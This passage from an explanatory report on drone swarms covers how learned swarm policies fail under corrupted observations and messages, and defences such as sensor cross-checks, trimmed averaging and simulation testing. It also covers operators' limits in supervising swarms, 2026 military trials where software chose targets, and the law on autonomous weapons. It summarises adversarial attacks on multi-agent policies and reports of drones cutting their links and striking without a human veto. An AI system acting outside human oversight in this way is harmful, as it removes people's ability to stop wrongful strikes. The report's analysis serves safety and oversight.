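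Robustness to one type of disturbance did not carry over to others. A policy that coped with altered actions could still fail when its observations were wrong, and one that coped with small errors in every agent could still fail when a single agent had a large error. A developer who tests a swarm only with noisy motors therefore learns little about how it would handle a faulty camera. Under mild disturbances, the policies that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe.

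Robustness also depended on the training method, with MADDPG holding up better against altered actions and MAPPO against corrupted observations. Sharing one policy among agents reduced robustness and resilience on average. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy relies on teammates behaving the same way, which makes it vulnerable when some of them are disturbed. However, sharing helped when the agents were all of the same kind, as they are in most drone swarms, so the study does not support giving identical drones different policies.

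Choosing better training settings for each task improved robustness by about 35% and resilience by about 60%. One useful step was to save the version of the policy that did best under disturbance instead of the last one trained. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because the team chose the settings using the same kinds of disturbance it used to measure the gains.

### Corrupted observations and messages

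Drones that cooperate need roughly consistent information. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of small errors that make agents' observations disagree. In 22 simulated tasks, including foraging, warehouse work and a combat game, these errors could seriously disrupt cooperation even when the researchers had no access to the agents' policies. Performance fell fastest in foraging tasks where all the agents had to act on the same item at once.

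Sometimes the team finished the job but took longer, in the worst case nearly four times as long. With a delay like that, a quadcopter with 20 minutes of battery could run out of power before it finishes. Operators should therefore treat unexplained delays as a possible sign of corrupted data.

Errors can also enter a swarm through radio messages. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, corrupted messages to one agent at a time in teams that either shared their full observations or sent one of four short learned messages. In a simulation of up to 20 vehicles crossing four junctions, the teams that shared observations went from an average of 0.14 collisions per run to as many as 22, while the teams with short messages went from 0.16 to at most 0.67. A short code limits how much corrupted data can change what the receiver does.

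Short messages also carry less useful information. In a navigation task with three agents, an average of 2.7 reached the goal when they shared intact observations, compared with 1.85 when they used short messages. The worst corruption reduced the average for shared observations to 2.27, still above the 1.85 for short messages. Standen and colleagues tested only two ways of communicating, and some corrupted messages improved performance, which suggests that the agents were not fully trained. Still, the junction results are a good reason to send no more data than the task needs.

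Corrupted observations can make a team unsafe even when it has been trained to respect safety limits. In this kind of training, agents maximise a reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted the observations of some agents in such teams. In one simulated task with robotic hands, the average safety cost rose from 0 to 21.4 while the reward stayed close to normal, at 627 compared with 619. In a search, the equivalent would be a swarm that covers its area on schedule but flies dangerously close to trees.

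The attacker was assumed to have complete access to the trained policies, so this was a worst case. Whatever access an attacker has, operators need to monitor mission progress and safety separately, because progress can look normal while safety is getting worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the software's predicted safety cost with the actual cost and raising an alarm when they diverge.

### Authentication and cross-checking

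Authentication lets a drone check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This would stop an outsider from changing messages between drones, which is the attack Standen and colleagues tested. It would not stop the collisions that Yao and colleagues found, because the drone with the false position is a genuine member of the swarm and its messages carry valid codes.

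Some protocols detect a faulty member by checking whether it sends different data to different neighbours. Yao and colleagues point out that this check misses a drone that reports a false position, because every neighbour receives the same position and the swarm agrees on it. Civilian GPS signals also lack authentication, so a receiver cannot use it to reject false ones.

A better defence is to compare the GPS position with other sensors. If GPS shows that a drone has moved 20 metres sideways in a second while its accelerometer shows no sideways acceleration, the software can ignore the GPS reading. The other sensor must not be affected by the same false signal, which rules out a second GPS receiver but not a camera or laser scanner. Boldrer and colleagues' forest drones detected one another by laser scanner, so a false position in a radio message could not have affected them.

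Small position errors are hard to detect because many detectors ignore deviations no larger than ordinary GPS error. This is usually safe for a drone flying alone, but not for one whose neighbours steer by its position. A stricter threshold catches more of these errors but also raises more false alarms, which add up across a swarm. If each drone's detector averages one false alarm every ten hours, a swarm of 50 averages one every 12 minutes. If drones landed at every alarm, they would soon leave gaps in the search.

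### Trimmed averaging

When several drones measure the same thing, such as wind speed, their software can limit the effect of a bad report by trimming. Suppose five drones report 10, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 25 metres a second.

1. The software sorts the reports into 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 and 25.
2. It discards the lowest and the highest.
3. It averages the remaining three.

The trimmed mean is 10.1, while the ordinary mean is 13.04. A common version for robot networks is W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). Each robot compares the reports with its own value, discards up to *F* of those above it and up to *F* of those below it, and averages the rest with its own. It repeats this at every update until the healthy robots agree.

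The method works only if no more than *F* members are faulty. If two of the five drones had reported 25 and the software had discarded one report from each end, the result would have been about 15. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) warns that misjudging the number of bad members can reduce performance or prevent agreement. A common-mode failure is the extreme case, because most of the reports are faulty.

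The network also needs enough links. Verdoucq and colleagues' drones each reacted to just two others, so discarding the highest and lowest reports could leave a drone with only its own. Communicating with few neighbours therefore saves bandwidth but weakens protection against false data. Checking whether a large network has enough links is very slow. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) proposes a simpler test based on how many neighbours each healthy robot has, and *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a controller that limits the robots' movements to keep the network well enough connected. Alternatively, each robot can estimate how far to trust each neighbour, which generally requires fewer links.

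Trimming can still let through false reports that are only slightly off. If the fifth drone had reported 10.15 instead of 25, the software would have kept that report and arrived at 10.08. A small error hardly matters for wind speed, but it can matter a great deal for position. Trimming is also less useful for positions, because each drone is in a different place and is usually the only one reporting its own location.

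### Testing before flight

Designers can look for these weaknesses in simulation before a swarm flies. Yao and colleagues' tool does this for false positions. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar tool that sends an intruding drone near the swarm without touching it. The team tested three published algorithms, each at three swarm sizes. Without the intruder, 2% to 6% of missions failed (one to three in each set of 50). With it, between 52% and nearly 100% failed, depending on the algorithm, the swarm size and the search method. The team also reproduced some of the failures on real Crazyflie drones.

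Specific flaws in the rules caused the failures. One algorithm made drones swerve around the intruder without checking the new path for obstacles, and it had no rule to stop drones from colliding with one another. In another, repulsion from an obstacle and from the intruder could combine to push a drone into its neighbour. As that swarm grew from four drones to eight, the share of failures caused by collisions between its members rose from 10% to 68%, and one disturbance could set off a chain of collisions.

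Designers can correct flaws like these and rerun the test, which is much cheaper than discovering them in flight. But passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss flaws. The first version of Yao and colleagues' tool found no weakness in the potential-field algorithm, while the improved version found one in 86.5% of missions.

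## What human operators do and how much they can supervise

Tests before flight miss some flaws, so a swarm also needs someone who can notice when it goes wrong and correct it. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, add that an operator may have information the robots lack, and that the aims of a mission may change. Suppose the police tell the ranger supervising the six search drones that the missing walker's car has been found on the far side of the valley. The drones could not have sensed this, and the ranger now has to move the search.

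### Five ways to direct a swarm

The ranger can choose the swarm's behaviour, set its goals and boundaries, steer a leader, approve single actions or stop the drones. These methods depend on the radio link to different degrees:

| Method | What it needs from the link | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a behaviour | A short message now and then | The drones continue with the last behaviour |
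| Setting goals and boundaries | Nothing after launch, unless the plan changes | The drones follow a plan that may be out of date |
| Steering a leader | A nearly continuous link to one drone | The leader loses its guidance, and so do its followers |
| Approving single actions | A picture down and an answer back, in time to be useful | The drones have to wait or give up the action |
| Stopping | A message that reaches every drone at any moment | The drones carry on unless their software stops them |

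An operator could change the behaviour of a whole swarm by sending three numbers. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups with rules much like those of Reynolds's boids, and a separate radius for each rule. Changing the three radii can turn a loose cluster into a rotating ring or a group that flies in parallel. However, the same radii can produce different formations depending on how the members start out.

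Operators can load goals and boundaries onto the drones before launch. The ranger might outline the search area, prioritise the strips near a cliff and exclude the ground beside a railway. If the link fails before the police call the ranger, the drones will stay inside these limits and search the wrong side of the valley.

The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project description, *Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, lists three ways to influence a swarm: using leaders, changing the rules that members follow, and changing their environment. Steering a leader requires a good link to only one drone, but the others must be close enough to respond to it, and its turns take time to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Kolling and colleagues also mention operators who control a "predator" that the other members avoid, which lets a person drive a group away from a place.

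Approval takes longer. If a picture of a possible walker takes 2 seconds to arrive, the ranger studies it for 10 and the answer takes half a second, the drone has to hover for 12.5 seconds. A designer could save this time by letting the drone take a closer look unless the ranger objects. People often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". The difference matters most when the link fails, because a drone that needs approval then does nothing, while one that goes ahead unless vetoed will proceed. A veto is also useless if the drone doesn't wait long enough to receive it. If the drone waits 5 seconds before moving in, the ranger's objection arrives 7.5 seconds late.

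### Stopping, and losing the link

A stop command is the simplest command to send, but it has to reach every drone. In Phillips and colleagues' outdoor tests, about 40% of messages were lost. If losses at that rate are independent, a single stop message would reach all six search drones only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). Sending it five times would raise the chance to 94%. With 50 drones, five attempts would reach them all only 60% of the time, and ten attempts 99.5%. Drones can also relay the order to one another. Each should confirm receipt, because otherwise the ranger cannot tell a drone that is stopping from one that has missed the order.

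A pilot can lose control of even a single drone. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) describes how this happened with a coastguard drone on 1 March 2026. Pilots had flown the drone eight times from a docked ship without trouble. On the next flight it accelerated, stopped responding to commands, flew along a building and crashed into it. A stop button that relied on the same commands would not have helped.

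Designers have to choose in advance what a drone does when it loses contact, and no choice suits every situation. Hovering drains the battery, landing may put the drone in a lake, and flying home may bring several drones together on the same route. Continuing the search is often best for a civil mission over empty ground, but the operator then can't correct a mistake.

A swarm can also lose contact with only some of its members. Suppose drone 5 misses the order to cross the valley. It keeps bidding for strips the others have dropped, and the ranger's map may still show six drones moving together. One remedy is to number the orders, so that a neighbour holding order 8 can pass it to a drone that still has order 7. The map should also show when each drone last made contact.

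The Pentagon's Orchestrator project is a competition to build software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for groups of uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes guidance that the software must work with intermittent links and show operators the real state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". The display requirement is sensible because an operator who knows the link is down can at least warn people nearby, while one who trusts an outdated display may issue orders that no drone receives.

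### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is an estimate of the number of robots that one person can supervise. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to attend to it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a search drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a ranger's time, the ranger can help four other drones while it works. The fan-out, or the number of drones one person can supervise, is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

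With five drones, the ranger has no time to spare, because five interactions of 15 seconds fill the whole 75-second cycle. The estimate works only if the drones need help one after another at even intervals. A standard queueing calculation shows what happens if both times vary widely around the same averages (strictly, if they follow exponential distributions):

| Drones | Share of time the ranger is busy | Average wait for the ranger |
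|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s |
| 10 | 99% | 76 s |

With ten drones, each spends more time waiting for the ranger than working. This calculation underestimates the waiting because it assumes that the drones need help independently. A gust or a loss of GPS can affect all of them at once, and the last drone in a group of five would then wait a minute.

Interaction time must also include the time it takes to switch between drones. If the ranger needs 10 seconds to work out a drone's situation before giving 15 seconds of help, the estimate falls to 60 / 25 + 1 = 3.4, or three drones. Neglect time also varies, because a drone that can fly alone for minutes over an open field may need help every few seconds among trees.

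Some claims for military swarms are far higher. In *Sweden to field fast-tracked ‘swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*, Jennings reports that the minister said in January 2025 that a single soldier would be able to control up to 100 small drones. If each interaction took 15 seconds, a fan-out of 100 would require each drone to work alone for almost 25 minutes, longer than the 20-minute flights of Vásárhelyi and colleagues' first outdoor flock. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the soldier would have about 0.6 seconds for each interaction.

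The claim is more plausible if the soldier directs the swarm as a group. Fan-out was designed for robots that need separate attention, whereas one order to spread out takes the same effort for ten drones as for a hundred. But each object the drones report still needs a separate decision, so a soldier might steer a swarm comfortably without being able to check what it finds. If each of 100 drones reports one possible person every ten minutes, the soldier receives ten reports a minute and has six seconds for each.

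Observing a large swarm is hard. Kelly's 25 decentralised agents sent their operator about ten messages a second, so a display has to summarise them, and a summary can mislead the operator. For example, if half the search drones are at each end of a field, their average position is in the middle, where there are no drones.

### Commands at the wrong time

Intervening more often does not always help, because a flock takes time to respond and an operator who doesn't allow for this may correct it twice. In the 2014 outdoor flock, a drone took about 1.5 seconds to follow a change in its target velocity, on top of the delay in its data. If an operator orders a 30-degree turn, sees little change after a second and orders another 30 degrees, the flock will turn 60 degrees. The operator then has to turn it back, with the same delay.

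A command can also arrive when the swarm is poorly arranged to carry it out. Suppose the six drones are in a line across a field, 120 metres apart, and each can exchange messages with drones up to 100 metres away. When a search ends, they head for the middle at 10 metres a second. The ranger will then steer one of the middle drones north, and the others will follow any neighbour in range.

If the ranger turns north after 10 seconds, the two outermost drones are 200 metres from the middle and 120 metres from their nearest neighbours, so they receive nothing to follow and stay behind. If the ranger waits until 20 seconds, they are within 100 metres of the middle and all six drones can leave together. Waiting the extra 10 seconds takes less time than going back for two drones.

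A swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while before giving the next command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. Waiting too long wastes time, because the drones do nothing useful once they have gathered. Researchers on the Carnegie Mellon project ask whether there is a best time for human input and in which environments human control does harm. They also ask what happens when an operator's picture of the swarm is wrong, which would make good timing difficult even for an experienced person. A display could help by predicting how the swarm would respond to an order given now or ten seconds later.

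### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it against other evidence. An operator may approve a false alert, or miss something because the software did not flag it. Suppose 10 of the software's 100 alerts are wrong. A ranger who studies each picture and catches 80% of the errors lets two through. If the ranger comes to trust the software and catches only 20%, eight get through, and each is still recorded as approved by a person.

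Accurate software can make operators trust it too much, because someone who has seen hundreds of correct alerts in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Bad software, or software whose alerts are mostly false because real targets are rare, can lead operators to disregard it, as when analysts gave up on Project Maven's flickering markings.

One way to measure automation bias is to mix known false alerts into a training session. A ranger who approves 15 of 20 pictures that show only bushes is catching a quarter of the errors. The overall approval rate does not measure this, because a careful operator also approves most alerts when most are right.

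InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of an article by Katrina Manson, describes a Pentagon trial in June 2026 in which drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and the commanders refused. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota pickups in a desert. The refusals are good evidence that a person can catch a serious error, but these commanders were testing unproven systems and had reason to be suspicious. The trucks' location also gave them a clue that did not depend on recognising the vehicle.

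### Who chose the targets in 2026

That trial was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous swarms. The official said people were "on the loop" in these tests, but described a commander confirming each target, which many people would call "in the loop". Who chose the target and what the software did next are therefore safer guides to a system than the label.

Manson, a reporter, watched the US company Auterion demonstrate five quadcopters on a farm in Maryland. Using the picture from the lead drone's camera, an operator chose an old British tank and five points on it to hit, then pressed one button. Software flew the drones the last 200 metres until they struck the tank with chalk-filled dummy charges. This last stage didn't require learned coordination, because each drone already had its own point to track.

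Accounts of Auterion's earlier test for Swarm Forge, on 8 January, are less consistent. The Pentagon released a video of under 90 seconds in which one drone led three others against three dummy tanks. A narrator said that the leader "will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets. Auterion's version seems more likely, because it described that particular test and a company selling autonomy has little reason to understate what its drones did on their own. However, the public evidence is a short video chosen by the Pentagon, which sponsors the programme.

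Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that a commander always checks a target found by the software before a strike, but that the technology could already work without this check. He also said drones with Auterion's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. Those drones attacked individually, so even if the number is right, it is not evidence of swarming.

Reports disagree about the operator's part in a test by Shield AI, another US company. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight in which the company's Hivemind software coordinated several Hornet drones and a V-BAT, an aircraft that relayed messages between them. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) claims in its headline that the operator is no longer needed, and reports that the software redistributed targets between drones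 without human intervention.

Shield AI, the developer, makes a more modest claim in *Powered by Hivemind*. It says operators defined the targets and kept the decision to engage, while the software handled timing, formation and route changes. Both accounts could be accurate if people chose the targets and the software then divided them among the aircraft. The operator would still be necessary in that case, and the company says operators kept command throughout. Its account is marketing material, and the evidence that the software coordinated different aircraft also comes from the company. Written rules or a planner can control timing and formation, so the flights do not show that the coordination was learned.

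Software chose the target in a January 2026 test in Sweden, but only one drone took part. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the system relied on a map drawn by a human. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises Amir's article, people set the mission and pressed the start button. The software then detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

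The people who drew the map chose where an attack could happen, and the software chose what to attack within that area. How much control this gave people depends on what else was inside the boundary. A map can exclude every civilian on a cleared test range but not in a town. The link stayed up throughout, so the test did not show what would happen if it were lost. The published details come mainly from the developer, Scaleout Systems. BAE Systems Bofors, whose event it was, did not mention the strike in its press release.

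Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's statement that ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without human input in the final decision. That would leave operators no chance to veto a strike. This is the most far-reaching claim about a group of drones, but also one of the least well supported. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the claim alone does not show how the drones coordinated.

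SwarmMaster, from the French company **Thales**, is at an earlier stage. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that Thales has begun flight trials of the system, which is meant to let drones work together under a single operator. Thales' product page, *SwarmMaster Droneteaming*, describes decentralised coordination by onboard software and a data link that is not permanent, which the company says protects the operator. The page lists attack among the possible missions but does not specify who would choose the targets.

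Thales also promises to keep a "human-in-the-loop" in *AI-Driven Swarm Control*. With an intermittent link, this is possible only if the drones wait for approval until contact returns, or if the operator approves actions in advance. Advance approval resembles the Swedish map, because the operator sets conditions and the software later judges whether they apply. Thales showed an autonomous swarm in October 2024, but its descriptions do not make clear whether the drones had learned to coordinate or were following written rules.

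The public documents for the Pentagon's drone swarm competition set out requirements rather than results, so they do not yet show who chooses targets in practice. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces up to $100 million in prizes, awarded in increasingly difficult stages, and quotes a general as saying that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), people familiar with the project said that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority.

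Translation can still affect what drones do. In one example order from Breaking Defense, vehicles must hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person sets the line, but a program later has to determine whether an object is a threat and whether it has crossed. A translator that misplaces the line or drops "unless" could change the result without choosing any target. The software could reduce this risk by drawing its interpretation on a map and asking the operator to confirm it before the vehicles move.

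### Reconstructing a decision afterwards

A record of the operator's selections would easily settle the disagreement over who chose the targets in January. Explaining a decision by a decentralised swarm takes much more information. Suppose the walker was in strip 7, which no drone searched. Drone 4 had won the strip in an auction, then left to help drone 2 examine a doubtful shape. Drone 4 broadcast that strip 7 was free again, but drone 5, the only other drone nearby, never received the message. The ranger's map still showed the strip as assigned. Each drone followed its rules, and no single log shows the full sequence of events.

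Even the order of events can be unclear from drones' logs. Toumieh and Floreano warned that ordinary computer clocks can drift 180 milliseconds apart in half an hour. If the receiving drone's clock is that far behind the sender's, a message sent at noon and delivered 15 milliseconds later will be logged as arriving 165 milliseconds before noon. An investigator could then conclude that the drone acted on the message before it was sent.

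Numbering the messages solves most of this problem. If every log records the number of the last message received from each neighbour, an investigator can work out what data a drone had when it acted, without relying on the clocks. A useful set of logs would also include:

- the version of the software and the policy's parameters
- the policy's inputs and outputs, and any command that a safety filter changed
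- the state of every radio link
- the operator's orders, and what the screen showed at the time
- how long the operator looked at each picture before approving it

The last item could expose automation bias, because an approval after half a second is poor evidence that anyone examined the picture.

Most of this takes little storage. If a drone receives ten 100-byte messages a second from each of six neighbours, it will record about 7 megabytes in a 20-minute flight. That fits easily on a drone with a companion computer, but not on a nano-drone with only a few megabytes of memory. Video at 5 megabits a second would take 750 megabytes on the same flight, so a designer might keep only the seconds around each detection. The drone should also send copies of the most important entries to neighbours or to the ground, since a crash can destroy the originals.

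If the log holds a policy's complete inputs and parameters, an investigator can rerun the policy and check that it produces the same action. If the policy chooses at random between actions, the log must also include the random numbers. The investigator can then add or remove a message and run the policy again. For example, if strip 7 went unsearched and drone 5 takes it over in the rerun when given a message it never received, the loss of that message explains the gap. This is more reliable than trying to infer a reason from thousands of parameters, but it shows only which inputs mattered, not whether the policy would behave well in other situations.

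Operators may be unable to access some records. *Strength in swarms*, the British Army's account of a 2026 experiment that also looked at keeping people in control, describes a British server that passes a swarm's intelligence directly to American and Australian servers. If an ally's drones act on a false detection from a British swarm, investigators may need logs from more than one country to trace the error.

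## Rules on autonomous weapons and responsibility for swarms

Investigators can use good logs to establish why a swarm struck a particular vehicle. Whether the strike was lawful depends on international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit what armed forces may do in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes this law, and governments take its interpretations seriously but are not bound by them.

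The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The definition covers mines and some shipboard missile defences, and does not require AI. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or follow a target a person has picked. By this definition, the Swedish drone that ranked and attacked a vehicle was an autonomous weapon, but Auterion's quadcopters in Maryland were not, because an operator had chosen the tank.

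### What a commander must foresee

Suppose a commander sends a swarm against enemy air-defence radars. The drones divide a district among themselves, and each strikes whatever its software recognises as a radar vehicle. At launch, the commander does not know which vehicles the drones will strike, or exactly where and when.

The legal judgement still has to come before launch, because no person makes any decisions afterwards. The ICRC concludes that the commander must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the swarm is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It treats each strike on a separate target as an attack that begins at activation, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack and when it starts.

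**Distinction** means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A radar vehicle is a military objective by nature. A civilian lorry becomes one by use when it carries troops to the front, and stops being one when it goes back to carrying food. A system can't detect that change by matching the lorry's shape and heat to a stored description. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to fire.

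Even when the target is a radar, a small error rate can make a mistake very likely over a long mission. Suppose two civilian lorries a minute drive through the district and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example. If it checks each lorry once and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is about 10% in five minutes, when ten lorries pass, and 91% in two hours, when 240 pass. A commander who could defend the five-minute mission might not be able to defend the two-hour one, although the drones are the same.

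**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power. Destroying one radar may achieve little if the others survive, so the ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh each strike as part of disabling the whole air-defence system. But if a swarm is hunting unconnected vehicles, each strike needs its own justification. In Lott and Honary's simulations, robots that missed a message sometimes went to a target that a teammate had already reached. If an armed drone did this, its strike could harm more civilians for no further military advantage.

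**Precautions** are the feasible steps a commander must take to spare civilians. They include verifying targets, choosing weapons that reduce harm, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and cancelling an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Nobody can cancel an attack by a swarm that has cut its radio link, as ten Ukrainian drones reportedly did. The ICRC does not regard a self-deactivation feature alone as sufficient. If it is feasible to use a weapon that allows a person to intervene, the law may require the commander to use it instead.

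The ICRC is most sceptical about swarms whose group behaviour emerges from learned rules. It argues that a commander can predict such a swarm only as a set of probabilities, and concludes that it would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful in any setting. That goes too far as a general rule, because gunners also use probabilities to plan for the scatter of artillery shells, and the policies in the earlier experiments were mostly fixed before flight. The better objection is that gunners have measured how shells scatter, while tests of a swarm may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a new place or a larger group. Batra and colleagues' simulated drones collided far more often in groups larger than the one they had trained in, which a commander with only the small-group results could not have foreseen.

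### Who answers for a wrongful strike

If a swarm hits a bus carrying civilians, the state that launched it is responsible for any breach of the law and may owe compensation, even if software picked the target. Individual guilt is harder to prove because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts accept recklessness. A commander who launched the swarm into a busy town without finding out what could trigger a strike might be found reckless, but one who relied in good faith on a test report probably would not.

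Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime. Its developers may have trained the policy years earlier for a different war. Critics call this a responsibility gap. In an interview ThePrint published in March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN expert talks, described the dispute over whether new rules are needed to close such gaps. Existing law already places its obligations on states and individuals, not machines.

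Conventional weapons also kill civilians by accident without anyone being guilty of a crime, so this gap in responsibility is not new. A decentralised swarm widens it, because a strike on civilians may result from a combination of a training choice, a lost message and a badly drawn boundary, none of them reckless in itself. Armed forces could narrow the gap by naming before each launch who vouches for the tests, who approves the boundary and who can call the drones back.

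### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and replaced with a revised version in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that this can mean judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of it. The 2023 version does not require a person to approve each target, although people often describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop.

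The testing requirements oblige developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

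Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and before fielding. Each time, the reviewers are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack.

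Semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets an operator has selected, are exempt as well. Those on uncrewed aircraft must be designed not to pick new targets when communications fail. A swarm that divides an operator's targets among its drones might therefore qualify, but not if it looks for replacement targets after losing contact.

The directive is difficult to apply to swarms because officials review a weapon system, and a swarm can be a changing combination of systems. Suppose officials have approved a scout drone and an attack drone separately, and new software then lets the scout's detections redirect the attack drone. The combination can make mistakes that neither drone could make alone, even though neither aircraft has changed. A sensible review would cover the coordination software, the largest permitted group and how the drones behave when they lose messages.

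Congress has limited means of checking whether this happens. It requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, to report annually on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress could not tell from a list of approved weapons whether anyone had tested them together. The directive is also a policy rather than a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote.

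### Human control as a legal idea

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference in Geneva, urged states to act now to preserve such control. *Rolling Text* (December 2025), a draft by the UN expert group CCW GGE on LAWS, called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life, and for a new legal review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets.

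These phrases can all be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, a person must approve each target. On a looser one, a person need only choose the type of target, the area and the time, as the people who drew the Swedish map did. That person can still have real control if they know what else is in the area and how the software behaves there. Without that knowledge, starting the system gives them control in name only. Approving each target can also be control in name only if the operator has just a few seconds to decide.

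The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links control to testing, and recommends that states keep the draft requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This is more useful than arguing over whether control is "meaningful", which an engineer cannot test, because an engineer can test whether a weapon stays inside its boundary.

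### The decision in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

An expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to draft possible elements of an agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, records In den Bosch's summary. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that existing law applies, require human judgement and control, and cover risk reduction and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and partly fundamental changes at the last minute.

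The review conference, which had to decide what to do with this text, ended on 21 November after an all-night session. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, states that the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the instrument.

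The conference thus moved from discussing rules to developing them, but left open whether they will bind anyone. Because the experts still need consensus, a state that opposes binding rules can keep opposing them until 2028. The Guardian noted that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions left after a war.)

Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It supported human control but wanted each state to decide what form this takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

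The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to the Science Diplomat. News reports differ on how much the country contributed to the outcome. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both Russia and the United States. Russia may have made the decisive objection, but the US proposal was also incompatible with a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

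**More than 100 states want a treaty**, according to Bot Mutiny. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate one within a year. Britain and China were less specific in September, when both welcomed the experts' report and wanted a new mandate that all parties could accept.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027. It judged the experts' July draft good enough to start from, but regretted that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

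Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, describes a possible way around the deadlock, in which a majority of the parties, at least 65, convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. If more than 100 states really want a treaty, there are enough of them to do this. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the opponents include two of the world's largest military powers.

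### A ban, limits or existing law

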